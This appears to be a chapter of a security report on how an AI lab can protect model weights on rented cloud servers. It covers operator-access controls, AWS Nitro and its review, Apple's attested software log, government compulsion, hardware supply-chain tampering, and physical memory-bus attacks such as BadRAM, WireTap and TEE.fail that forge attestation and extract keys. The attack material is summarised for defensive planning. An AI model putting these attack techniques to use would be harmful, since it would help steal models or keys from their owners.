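| Access needs approval and is logged | A check in the operator's software | A request beforehand or a log entry afterwards | Anyone who gets approval or bypasses the check |
| No mechanism exists | The system has no command that returns the data | Design documents and outside reviews | Whoever can add such a command |

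### Approval and access logs

Microsoft and Google sell products that require a customer's approval before their staff can access its data, or that log the access. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure, an engineer who needs a customer's data sends a request, which the customer can approve or reject. The request expires if the customer doesn't answer within four days. Google Cloud's Access Approval works similarly, and its Access Transparency logs what Google's staff did and why.

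These products help against a curious or careless employee who uses the normal support tools. But they exist because the operator's staff can reach the data, and they have exceptions. According to Microsoft's documentation, emergencies and outside legal demands do not trigger a Lockbox request. Google may omit an access from the customer's log if the law forbids disclosing it.

Approval also depends on the identity system. An intruder impersonating the lab's administrator, which the 2025 Entra ID flaw made possible, could presumably approve requests in the lab's name. Logs would probably be read too late to stop a theft, because a 1 TB model can be copied out in under two minutes.

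Even an honest approver may not understand what they are approving. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. These engineers could not have direct access, so US staff with security clearances, called digital escorts, entered commands for them. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. ProPublica described this as a risk but did not report a theft. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using engineers in China for this work.

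A lab that approves a support request can read the stated reason but, like those escorts, may not know what the engineer's script does. It is safer to remove the weights from the server before letting anyone in.

### How AWS Nitro works without a login

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, makes the most detailed commercial claim that no access mechanism exists. It covers the Nitro System, which has run all new types of AWS virtual machine since 2018. AWS says there is "no mechanism for any system or person to log in" to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, even for staff with the highest privileges.

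An ordinary cloud server runs its management software on the same CPUs as its customers' programs. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that Nitro separates them by running networking, storage and management on Nitro Cards, which are small computers with their own processors inside the server. The main card, the Nitro Controller, is the only route between the server and the control plane.

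The hypervisor on the main CPUs divides up memory and processors and assigns devices to virtual machines. It has no shell (a program for typing commands), network software or general-purpose file system. If an administrator wants to restart a lab's virtual machine, the command goes through these steps:

1. A control plane service sends an encrypted request to the Nitro Controller.
2. The controller checks who sent the request and whether that service may make it, then logs it.
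3. The controller passes the command to the hypervisor over a private channel.
4. The hypervisor restarts the machine and returns the result.

The controller accepts only a fixed set of commands, and AWS says that none of them returns customer data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that the hypervisor and the controller never initiate communication, so even routine measurements leave the server only when the control plane requests them. If either component tries to initiate communication, AWS treats this as a sign of a bug or an intrusion and raises an alarm.

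A third part, the Nitro Security Chip, keeps the CPUs and any BMC from starting until the controller has checked their firmware. It also stops a customer who rents the whole server from rewriting that firmware and leaving the altered version in place for the next tenant.

A drawback of this design is that AWS engineers cannot debug a production server in place, so for some rare faults they have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware.

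The design's main weakness, from a lab's point of view, is that AWS can change it. AWS can replace the hypervisor and the cards' firmware while customers' machines keep running, and customers would notice almost nothing. This is good for security updates, but a new version could add a command, and the weights would still be in memory when it was installed. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* says that several people must review each change and that AWS introduces changes in stages. This makes it hard for one dishonest engineer to add a backdoor. But all the reviewers work for AWS, so the process does not restrain the company's leadership in the same way.

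### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, which later audited Google's Private AI Compute, to review the design of its Nitro System. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) describes the work as an architecture review focused on specific claims. The full report, cited here in its French edition, is *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023). NCC Group interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and watched demonstrations by screen sharing. It also used an AWS system to read internal design documents, without taking copies. AWS had blacked out parts of one document.

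NCC Group examined seven claims and concluded that Nitro's architecture fully supported all of them:

| Claim | What a lab should still ask |
|---|---|
| No employee can log in to the server | Could a later version add a login? |
| No administrative command can reach customer content on the server | Same |
| No employee can read local storage or encrypted network disks | Has the lab encrypted every disk? AWS still allows unencrypted ones |
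| No employee can read encrypted network traffic | Does all of the lab's traffic use this encryption? |
| Every administrative command requires authentication and authorization | Who issues the credentials? |
| AWS logs every administrative command | Can the lab see the log? |
| Servers run only tested, signed software from an authorized service | Who holds the signing keys? |

Some details support AWS's case. Administrators' credentials expire quickly and work only for specified resources, and quotas limit how many servers one person can affect. Redford and Kuan judged that an attacker who abused these commands could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

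The exclusions matter more to a lab. NCC Group did not assess the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards, the software on them or physical security. It did no hands-on testing and did not review in any depth how AWS had built individual components. NCC Group says it cannot vouch that what AWS told it was accurate or that the real system follows the design. It also gives no assurance about later changes, whether AWS makes them by choice or is compelled to.

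Redford and Kuan reason partly from motives, noting that employee access to customer data would be against AWS's business interests and that authorized staff have incentives not to make malicious changes. This is probably true in ordinary circumstances, but incentives aren't a technical barrier, and an unusually valuable set of weights could change them.

AWS's announcement that NCC Group had "affirmed our claims" fairly describes the design review, but a customer could easily take it to mean that NCC Group had tried to break into a Nitro server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the review as outside verification of Nitro, but warn that outsiders can find it difficult to verify how an operator implements such restrictions.

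AWS has also put the promise in its contract. According to Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, the AWS Service Terms state that staff have no "technical means or APIs" to access customers' content on Nitro machines. If this turned out to be false, a lab would have a legal claim, but that would not make its weights secret again.

The seven claims also do not mention AI accelerators. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS's goals for AI include keeping model weights away from the infrastructure operator and encrypting all exposed links between accelerators. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an AWS engineer, says the design enforces confidentiality across AI accelerators too. The 2023 report does not cover accelerators, so a lab should ask AWS for an outside review that includes the one it plans to rent.

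### Proofs about Nitro's isolation code

Before that review, AWS had used formal methods, which check mathematically that code is correct, on the Nitro Controller's startup code. AWS says it has also proved that no network input can cause a memory-safety error in the code that reads the controller's commands, such as writing outside the space reserved for a message. In 2025 it announced proofs for the Nitro Isolation Engine, the code that isolates customers. This small program sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can use. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the other parts of the hypervisor can reach customers' memory, registers and devices only through this program.

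Testing checks some of the states that a program can be in, whereas a proof covers every state in a mathematical model of the program. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced proofs of several properties, including that the program behaves as specified and that one virtual machine's operations cannot alter another's private state. The confidentiality proof compares two states of the system, s and t, which differ only in a guest's secrets and look identical to an observer. In simplified form, it shows that for every permitted action a:

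s ≈ t ⇒ step(s, a) ≈ step(t, a)

Here "≈" means the observer cannot tell the states apart. If the states still look identical after every action, the observer learns nothing about the secrets from watching the system run. The proof makes an exception for information the guest is allowed to release, such as data it sends out.

Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in a 2026 conference abstract. A program called Isabelle/HOL checks all of them, so a reader does not have to follow each step by hand.

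The proofs do not yet cover everything the engine does. Mulligan's announcement referred to correct behavior for "all operations", but Chong and colleagues list a narrower set, mainly the commands that create, run and remove virtual machines. They plan to cover the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs, but have not yet done so. This gap is especially relevant to a lab because its weights are in a GPU most of the time.

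AWS has also deployed the engine only on machines with Graviton5, its own CPU. AWS names the C9g, M9g and R9g families, which are CPU machines unsuited to running a large model.

The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and that the compiler correctly translates the source code into machine code. They would not rule out a leak through a processor flaw. Saidi says that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. That would let a lab's experts check what AWS has proved, but they would also need evidence that the server is running the same code, because AWS could replace the engine with an unproven version.

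### Apple's public log and Google's review

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that outsiders can check more of this for themselves. The service handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple's 2024 description of the design promises that staff have no remote login, even during an outage, and that servers keep no user data after answering. It ties those promises to the running software as follows:

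1. Apple records a hash of every production software image in a public log, and publishes the images for researchers to inspect.
2. Each server uses a key in its hardware to sign a measurement of the software it has started.
3. The user's phone checks that the measurement appears in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.

The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but cannot remove one without detection. Such logs usually store their entries in a tree of hashes, so changing an old entry would change the top hash, which outsiders have already saved. Proving that an entry is in the log takes about log₂(n) hashes for n entries, or about 10 for 1,000 entries, so a phone can check the proof quickly.

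Apple would have to publish any version of the software it made to spy on users, because phones would not use an unpublished one. Someone would still have to notice what that version did. Apple has released source code for some security-critical parts, but as of late 2025 outsiders could not rebuild the complete images and compare them with the published ones. They had to look for hidden functions in the finished programs, which is much harder. The check also relies on Apple keeping its hardware keys safe.

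Outsiders could verify less about Google's Private AI Compute because Google had not published the service's source code by late 2025. They had to rely on the NCC Group audit described earlier, which was more informative than a simple endorsement because it identified specific flaws. NCC Group also warned that Google as a whole could still expose user data.

AWS does not appear to publish a log of Nitro software images. It offers Attestable AMIs, machine images that a customer can lock against its own staff and verify through attestation. These let a lab check its own software, but that software still runs on AWS's hypervisor, and AWS signs the attestation evidence.

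### Whether this could protect weights

The same method could in principle protect a tenant's weights. The lab's key broker would take the place of the phone and release the weight key only to servers running software that appears in the log and that the lab has approved. The lab can keep a private list for its own program. A public log would be most useful for the operator's layers, because it would show whether the operator had given one customer a different version from everyone else.

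A lab can publish its serving program without revealing the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loader that contains no secrets and receives the weights and architecture only after attestation. The operator can inspect the loader, and the lab and the operator can each build it and compare the results. If the operator builds it alone, the lab cannot be sure that the finished program matches the source code.

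Weights are harder to protect than prompts, partly because they stay in memory for as long as the service runs, while a prompt can disappear seconds after the answer. An attacker who breaks into one server can also take all of the weights, since every server in the earlier example holds a full copy. On a fleet of 500 servers, the same attacker would see only about 0.2% of requests, spread across users at random, and Apple makes it hard to steer a particular user's requests to a particular server.

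Apple also does not rent the servers that run its service to outside labs. The closest example of a tenant using such a service may be Apple's plan to run part of it on Google Cloud, where Apple will be the customer.

### Judging a claim

A lab can put the same five questions to any operator that claims to have no access:

1. **What exactly does the operator claim?** The lab should write down which data, machines and people the claim covers. "Employees cannot log in" does not cover a technician at the rack, and a claim about virtual machines may not cover GPUs. The dispute over Anthropic's hosts showed how much can depend on one undefined word.
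2. **Who could change the design tomorrow?** The lab should ask who can sign new software, how many people must agree, and whether one executive manages them all. It should also ask whether updates reach machines that already hold weights.
3. **What ties the reviewed version to the running one?** The best answer is a measurement that the lab can compare with software a reviewer examined. A review date and a promise are much weaker.
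4. **Who paid for the review, and what did the reviewer see?** Operators usually pay, and this doesn't make a review worthless. The lab should check whether the reviewer tested real machines, chose what to examine and could publish bad results.
5. **What would reveal a breach of the promise?** The lab should look for evidence that the operator cannot suppress, such as a public log or a refusal by the lab's own broker.

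The answers for the three systems differ most on the third and fifth questions:

| Question | AWS Nitro | Private Cloud Compute | Private AI Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Customers' content on virtual machines | Users' requests to Apple | Users' requests to Google |
| Who can change the software | AWS | Apple, in a public log | Google |
| Link from reviewed to running version | AWS's word | Measurement checked by the user's phone | Attestation that Google controls |
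| Outside scrutiny | Design review that AWS commissioned | Anyone can inspect published images | Audit that Google commissioned |
| What could reveal a breach | AWS's own logs and alarms | An unexpected image in the log | Google's own checks, or another audit |

AWS's documents and NCC Group's review suggest that one person would find it difficult to gain access. A lab can therefore mark Nitro "checked but still trusted" if it is worried about a rogue AWS employee, but should mark it "trusted outright" if it is worried about AWS as a company.

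### Orders that compel an operator

Governments can also demand an operator's help. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives a valid order must hand over customer data in its possession or control, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

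A design without an access mechanism helps against a demand for existing data, because the operator can supply only what it can reach. If the weights are encrypted with a key that the lab holds, that would be ciphertext. The design helps less if a government orders the operator to change the system. In 2016 a US judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a locked iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so the higher courts never decided whether the order was lawful.

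Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue secret notices that can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from UK users after press reports that it had received such a notice.

A similar order could in theory require AWS to build a version of its Nitro hypervisor that copies memory. There is no public evidence of such an order, and it is unclear whether a court would uphold one. But AWS has the technical means to comply, and a secrecy clause could stop it from telling the lab. Requiring customer approval for access would not help, since Microsoft's Lockbox makes an exception for legal demands.

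The added risk from government orders to the operator depends on where the lab and the servers are. A US lab using a US cloud gains little by guarding against US orders to the operator, because the government could serve an order on the lab itself. It has more reason to worry about a data center abroad, where the local government may have no power over the lab but can compel the staff who run the building. The lab should assume that such a government can do anything the operator can, and choose which models to send there accordingly.

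## Physical access to running machines

Confidential VMs protect much less against someone who can open the server than against the host's software. Intel (2026) describes what the memory protections in TDX and SGX can stop. Logical integrity mode relies on the access checks described earlier, and cryptographic integrity mode also stores a short authentication code with each 64-byte line of memory.

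| Attacker's aim | Software attack | Physical attack, logical mode | Physical attack, cryptographic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Change data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
| Put back old data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

### Why server memory encryption leaks

Someone who taps the wires between the CPU and its memory modules sees only ciphertext. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. In simplified form, the ciphertext C of a block P at address a is:

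C = E_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a

Here E_K is encryption with the key K, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T_a is a value calculated from the address. The same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext until the key changes, because nothing else in the formula changes over time. AMD's SEV-SNP has the same weakness, as Wilke showed in a 2025 doctoral thesis.

Suppose a program works through a secret number two bits at a time. For each pair of bits, it writes one of four fixed values to the same block of memory. An attacker who taps the wires records these ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters:

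| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 7F | C4 | 7F | 21 | C4 | 7F |

The attacker can already tell that steps 1, 3 and 6 used the same bits. If the attacker has also watched the program process a number they know, they can work out which bits each encrypted value stands for, for example 7F = 10, C4 = 01 and 21 = 11. They can then read the secret, 10 01 10 11 01 10, without the encryption key.

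Model weights are hard to recover with this method because a block holds 16 one-byte weights, which could have 2^128 different values, and the program normally writes them only once. Cryptographic keys are easier to recover because signing programs often handle them in small pieces. A lab still shouldn't assume that weights in CPU memory are safe, since Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by studying ciphertext.

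A physical attacker can also record a line of memory and put it back later, and the CPU will decrypt the old data correctly. Intel's authentication code is 28 bits long, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. But a replayed line includes its original valid code, so it passes too.

To catch replays, the CPU could keep a counter for each line and change it with every write. An 8-byte counter per 64-byte line would take up an eighth as much space as the data, and protecting the counters would add memory traffic. Intel's original SGX for PCs had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 MB. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel moved to the weaker scheme to support up to 1 TB on servers. Even the 28-bit code takes up space meant for correcting memory errors.

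In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester and Wilke (2025) name two more fundamental solutions. One is strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. The other is to put the memory in the same package as the processor, which limits the memory's size.

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes memory modules that each have their own secret key and prove their identity to the processor. The module and processor then agree on a shared key and counter to authenticate the data passing between them. A lab using such modules would have to add the memory maker to its TCB.

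### Four attacks on server memory

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the wires that carry memory addresses, which the CPU does not encrypt (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They could see which parts of memory a protected program used, but not the data. Chuang and colleagues cite a cost of about $170,000 for such equipment. The four main attacks since then cost far less.

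BadRAM, published in December 2024, exploits a small chip on each memory module that reports the module's size to the processor. If the reported size is too large, two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The processor protects one of them, and the host uses the other to overwrite a guest's encrypted data. BadRAM used this method to forge SEV-SNP attestation reports.

BadRAM needs physical access to the module only once. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* (2024), an administrator may be able to carry out the attack through software, without physical access, if the module does not meet the standard. AMD and Intel now check for duplicate addresses when a server starts.

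Battering RAM gets around that check with an interposer, a circuit between the processor and its memory, which behaves normally during startup and then redirects addresses when the attacker flips a switch. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the cost at under 50 euros. The attack gave the researchers plaintext access to memory that SGX protects, and SecurityWeek reports that it broke SEV's attestation on fully patched systems.

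WireTap is a passive attack. Its interposer records repeated ciphertexts, as in the toy example, and the researchers used them to recover a server's SGX attestation key. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that an attacker can build the device from second-hand electronics.

In October 2025, some of the same researchers extended this approach to newer DDR5 memory with TEE.fail. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, but the interposer could monitor only one channel, so the researchers changed the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also controlled the timing of the protected program. The attack takes about three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

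Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from a fully updated Intel server by watching a single signing operation. Intel certifies this key for each machine, and both SGX and TDX attestation depend on it. They could then use the key to sign any TDX report on any computer.

TEE.fail's result against AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, running inside a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext from the host's software does not hide it from someone tapping the wires. Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting AMD attestation keys too, but the researchers don't claim this in their own summary.

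| Attack | Target | Memory | Equipment | Access needed | Result | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP | Modules with a rewritable configuration chip | About $10 | Module, once | Forged attestation | AMD: medium severity (5.3), startup check |
| Battering RAM | SGX, SEV-SNP | DDR4 | About $50 | Interposer left in the server | SGX plaintext; broken SEV attestation | Intel: out of scope |
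| WireTap | SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Interposer | SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Interposer and control of the host kernel | Intel attestation key; a guest's signing keys on AMD | Both: out of scope |

Intel did not issue vulnerability records for WireTap and Battering RAM because it had never promised protection against such attacks. Intel says that cryptographic integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, can help against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would not stop a device that only observes memory traffic. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected, and still excludes such attacks from the protection Intel promises. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the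 company plans no mitigation.

Current processors will probably stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the encryption engine with a microcode update.

Attackers can extract some keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

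### What a stolen CPU key means for GPU attestation

TEE.fail defeated Nvidia's attestation without extracting any keys from a GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation report from a different computer as their own. They broke two applications this way, including a chat interface for a language model. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

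The GPU's report was genuine, but it showed only that a real GPU in confidential mode existed somewhere. This is the weakness described earlier, which lets an attacker get the weight key with a forged CPU report and genuine GPU reports.

A list of approved GPUs does not help if the attacker is the operator, which already has the GPUs on the list. The lab should therefore trust the GPU's attestation no more than the CPU's.

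The lab could avoid this dependence if it could send the key directly to the accelerator, as with ASCEND-CC. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for meeting RAND's highest security level, calls that design promising. It notes that even on Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE.

### Memory inside the GPU package

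An attacker might instead try to read the plaintext weights in GPU memory, which is much harder to reach than CPU memory. CPU memory modules plug into standard slots, so an interposer can fit between a module and the board, whereas a data center GPU's memory is stacked beside the processor inside the same package.

Gu and colleagues say these packages are hard to open because of their many layers, dense wiring and protective coatings. They describe an Nvidia threat model in which an attacker can watch the PCIe link, rewrite the GPU's firmware or remove the GPU from the server. The model does not cover opening the package to tap its memory. The Nvidia document discussed earlier excludes physical attacks and side channels in general.

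In the hypothetical cluster, each GPU holds only an eighth of the weights, so a thief would need to read eight GPUs holding different shares. These GPUs could be in different servers, since every server splits the model in the same way. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the thief would need to try about 80 GPUs on average, or 2% of the cluster's 4,000. The operator would have to explain the loss of those GPUs, but a state could afford it.

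An attacker who can steal a CPU key for under $1,000 has little reason to attack GPU memory. It would become a more attractive target if chip makers fixed CPU attestation. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, and they list physical attacks as one of the gaps in today's commercial designs.

Hopper's unencrypted NVLink traffic remains exposed outside the GPU package. Gu and colleagues also cite research on electromagnetic side-channel attacks, in which an attacker measures signals that a GPU gives off.

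### Whether guards make these attacks impractical

Chip makers exclude physical attacks partly because they expect servers to be in secure buildings. Guards and cameras make it hard for an outsider to install an interposer, but the operator employs the guards, controls the cameras and decides when technicians open servers. Chuang and colleagues found that many services use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, although the chip makers rely on the operator for physical security.

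TEE.fail requires both a device on the memory wires and control of the host's operating system. A bribed technician may only be able to attach the device, and an intruder in the operator's network may only control the operating system, but an executive at the operator could arrange both.

If each of the 500 servers stops once a month for 30 minutes of maintenance, technicians have 6,000 routine opportunities a year to physically access a server. TEE.fail used a logic analyzer, which is test equipment that might look suspicious in a server hall, but the operator could take the server to a repair room.

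An operator could extract a CPU's attestation key before renting out the server, then use it months later on another machine to request the lab's model weights. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), Intel's provisioning key depends partly on the processor's security version. A firmware update that raises the version should therefore make the stolen key look out of date and force the attacker to extract a new one.

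Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from such an attack. In simple terms, an attack is worth the risk only if:

V > p × L + c

An attacker would weigh the value of the model weights against the cost of the attack and the expected loss from discovery, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss. If discovery would cost a large cloud provider $20 billion and has a 5% chance, the expected loss is $1 billion. That would deter most companies. It would matter less to a small GPU cloud near bankruptcy, and very little to an intelligence service that bribed or compelled the operator's staff, because the operator would suffer most of the loss.

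The chance of discovery could also be small. Battering RAM's interposer is invisible to the operating system, according to its designers, and a report signed with a stolen key looks genuine. The key broker's log is the one record the lab has that the operator does not control. If the log shows more key releases than there were server restarts, someone may be requesting the key from an extra machine. This check would fail if the operator used the forged report in place of a real restart.

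The size of the cluster offers little protection either, because one successful key release gives the attacker the whole model.

The argument about guarded buildings is therefore reasonable if the lab fears burglars or a technician acting alone, but not if it fears the operator's leadership or a state that controls the site, since either could use the guards to conceal an attack.

### What the lab can add

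The lab can reduce this reliance on the operator, but most physical measures require dedicated space. An ordinary cloud customer usually does not know which room its servers are in.

| Measure | What it can stop or reveal | What still depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's own cage and guards | Anyone opening a server unnoticed | Permission, the building, power and emergency access |
| Tamper sensors | Opening a rack or server | Installation and alarm connection, unless the lab controls both |
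| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Everything, if the operator employs both people |
| List of approved CPUs | Stolen keys from other machines | The honesty of the list and the machines on it |
| Proof of location | A machine in the wrong place | Often, the operator's own certificate |

A locked cage around the machines helps only if the lab controls who enters it. If the operator keeps a spare key for emergencies, the lab needs its own guard or a camera that sends pictures to the lab's office. A guard also needs training to recognize tampering, because a thin circuit added under a memory module could look like an ordinary part.

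Unmitigated Risk describes IBM's 4758, a hardware security module from the 1990s that erased its keys if someone opened it, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A GPU server is much harder to seal because it needs constant cooling, has many cables, and contains parts that technicians regularly replace.

A simpler sensor could cut the power when someone opens the server, which would soon clear the weights from GPU memory. The attacker could still install an interposer while the power was off, so the broker should refuse that server until the lab has inspected it. The sensor's alarm may travel over the operator's network, where the operator could block it, so the broker should treat a missing signal the same way.

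Where a two-person rule applies, the lab should supply one of the two people. Thiergart and colleagues require two people in areas holding protected models, but if both work for the operator, they could be following the same executive's orders. The lab's representative also has to understand the work being supervised, which Microsoft's digital escorts often did not.

Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only CPUs known to be in secure locations. The broker's list of chips applies this restriction, but it does not block a key stolen from a listed CPU. Lab staff could record the certificates themselves when the servers arrive and watch the machines from then on. Otherwise, the lab relies on the operator for both the list and the condition of the machines.

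Rezabek and colleagues also tie the machine to a data center. Their method combines the CPU's attestation report with a report from a physical or virtual TPM, which the cloud provider certifies as part of its own data center. The verifier checks that both reports describe the same software and come from the same machine. This blocks an attacker who runs a confidential VM on their own server and uses a TPM report from the cloud.

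The researchers built this method for TDX on bare-metal servers in Google Cloud. They say AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements it needs. More importantly for a lab, they assume that the provider will not tamper with its hardware and will certify its TPMs honestly. On ordinary virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM. The method therefore protects the lab against someone impersonating the cloud provider, but not against the provider itself.

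Network timing gives evidence that does not rely on the operator's certificate. Alpay and Alpay calculate the greatest possible distance r from a known computer as:

r = ½ × t × v

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of a signal in optical fiber, about two-thirds of the speed of light. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is within 79 km. The operator can add delay to make a nearby machine look farther away, but it can make a distant one look closer only by having a nearby machine answer instead. Alpay and Alpay use the GPU's timing fingerprint to detect such a substitute.

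Distinguishing between two buildings 500 meters apart would require timing accurate to about 5 microseconds, which is very difficult over the public internet. Even a perfect location check could not show whether someone had opened the server. A lab that rents ordinary virtual machines and considers the operator an adversary should mark the CPU "trusted outright", even if every attestation report passes.

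## Hardware supply, repair and disposal

An attacker can tamper with a server before the lab rents it, or obtain its parts after they leave the rack. The lab never owns the machine, so it learns about these stages mostly from records that other companies choose to share.

### From chip design to scrap

| Stage | Who holds the hardware | What someone could alter or take | Evidence that can reach the lab |
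|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Chip maker and its suppliers of design software and circuit blocks | The design itself | Almost none |
| Fabrication | A foundry such as TSMC | Circuits on the chip | The chip maker's word |
| Packaging and testing | Foundry or packaging company | Parts in the package; copies of the secret keys | A certificate for the chip's identity key |
| Board and server assembly | Contract factories and server makers | Extra circuits, swapped parts, firmware | A signed parts list, if the operator shares it |
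| Shipping | Carriers, distributors, customs | Anything reachable by opening the box | Delivery records and photos of seals |
| Installation | Operator and its contractors | Same | Operator's log, or the lab's own witness |
| Repair | Operator, server maker, repair depots | New parts going in, old parts coming out | Repair records; a new chip certificate |
| Disposal | Operator, recycler, later buyers | Drives, chips and their keys | A certificate of destruction |

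An attacker can do the most damage early in the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. But a foundry worker usually can't tell which chips will reach a particular lab, and altering all of them increases the risk of discovery. An attacker at the shipping or repair stage has fewer options but can target a specific machine.

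### Documented cases

The best evidence of tampering in transit is a 2010 internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes staff intercepting servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and taking them to a secret site. There they installed implants that could signal back to the agency, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. Photographs showed them opening a Cisco box, though Cisco said it had not known about the tampering.

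Counterfeits also reach buyers through ordinary distribution. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for a scheme to import tens of thousands of counterfeit Cisco network devices, some of which reached the US military.

AI servers have also been diverted from their recorded routes. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 over illegal exports of B300 GPUs to China. The scheme involved a trading firm on a list of approved buyers. The aim was smuggling, but a dealer who can divert a server could also open it and tamper with the hardware.

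Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. According to I-Connect007, the trackers were usually in the packaging, but in one 2024 case they were inside the servers. This report has less support because it relies on unnamed sources, and The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes that the government has not confirmed the practice. If the report is right, officials have already opened AI servers in transit and added hardware, though nothing suggests that the trackers could read data.

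### The Supermicro report

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware.

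Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board, so a lab should not treat the story as proven.

However, the method is feasible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins soldered a $2 chip to the board of a Cisco firewall, using about $200 of equipment. When the firewall started, the chip gave him administrator access.

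### The dispute over backdoors and location controls in AI chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator was concerned the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* reports that the regulator attributed the claim to American AI experts. The regulator does not appear to have published any test of a chip.

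Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in remote control would be a permanent flaw for attackers to exploit, unlike optional software that the user controls. The denial is plausible, since a hidden backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business if anyone found it. But a lab can't verify it, because Nvidia doesn't publish the chip's design and also signs the chip's attestation reports.

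Nvidia already offers location checks. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been diverted. In March 2026 an industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

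On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some AI cloud providers outside the US would have to use its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software. The tool, which is software rather than a hidden circuit, checks which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. It already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

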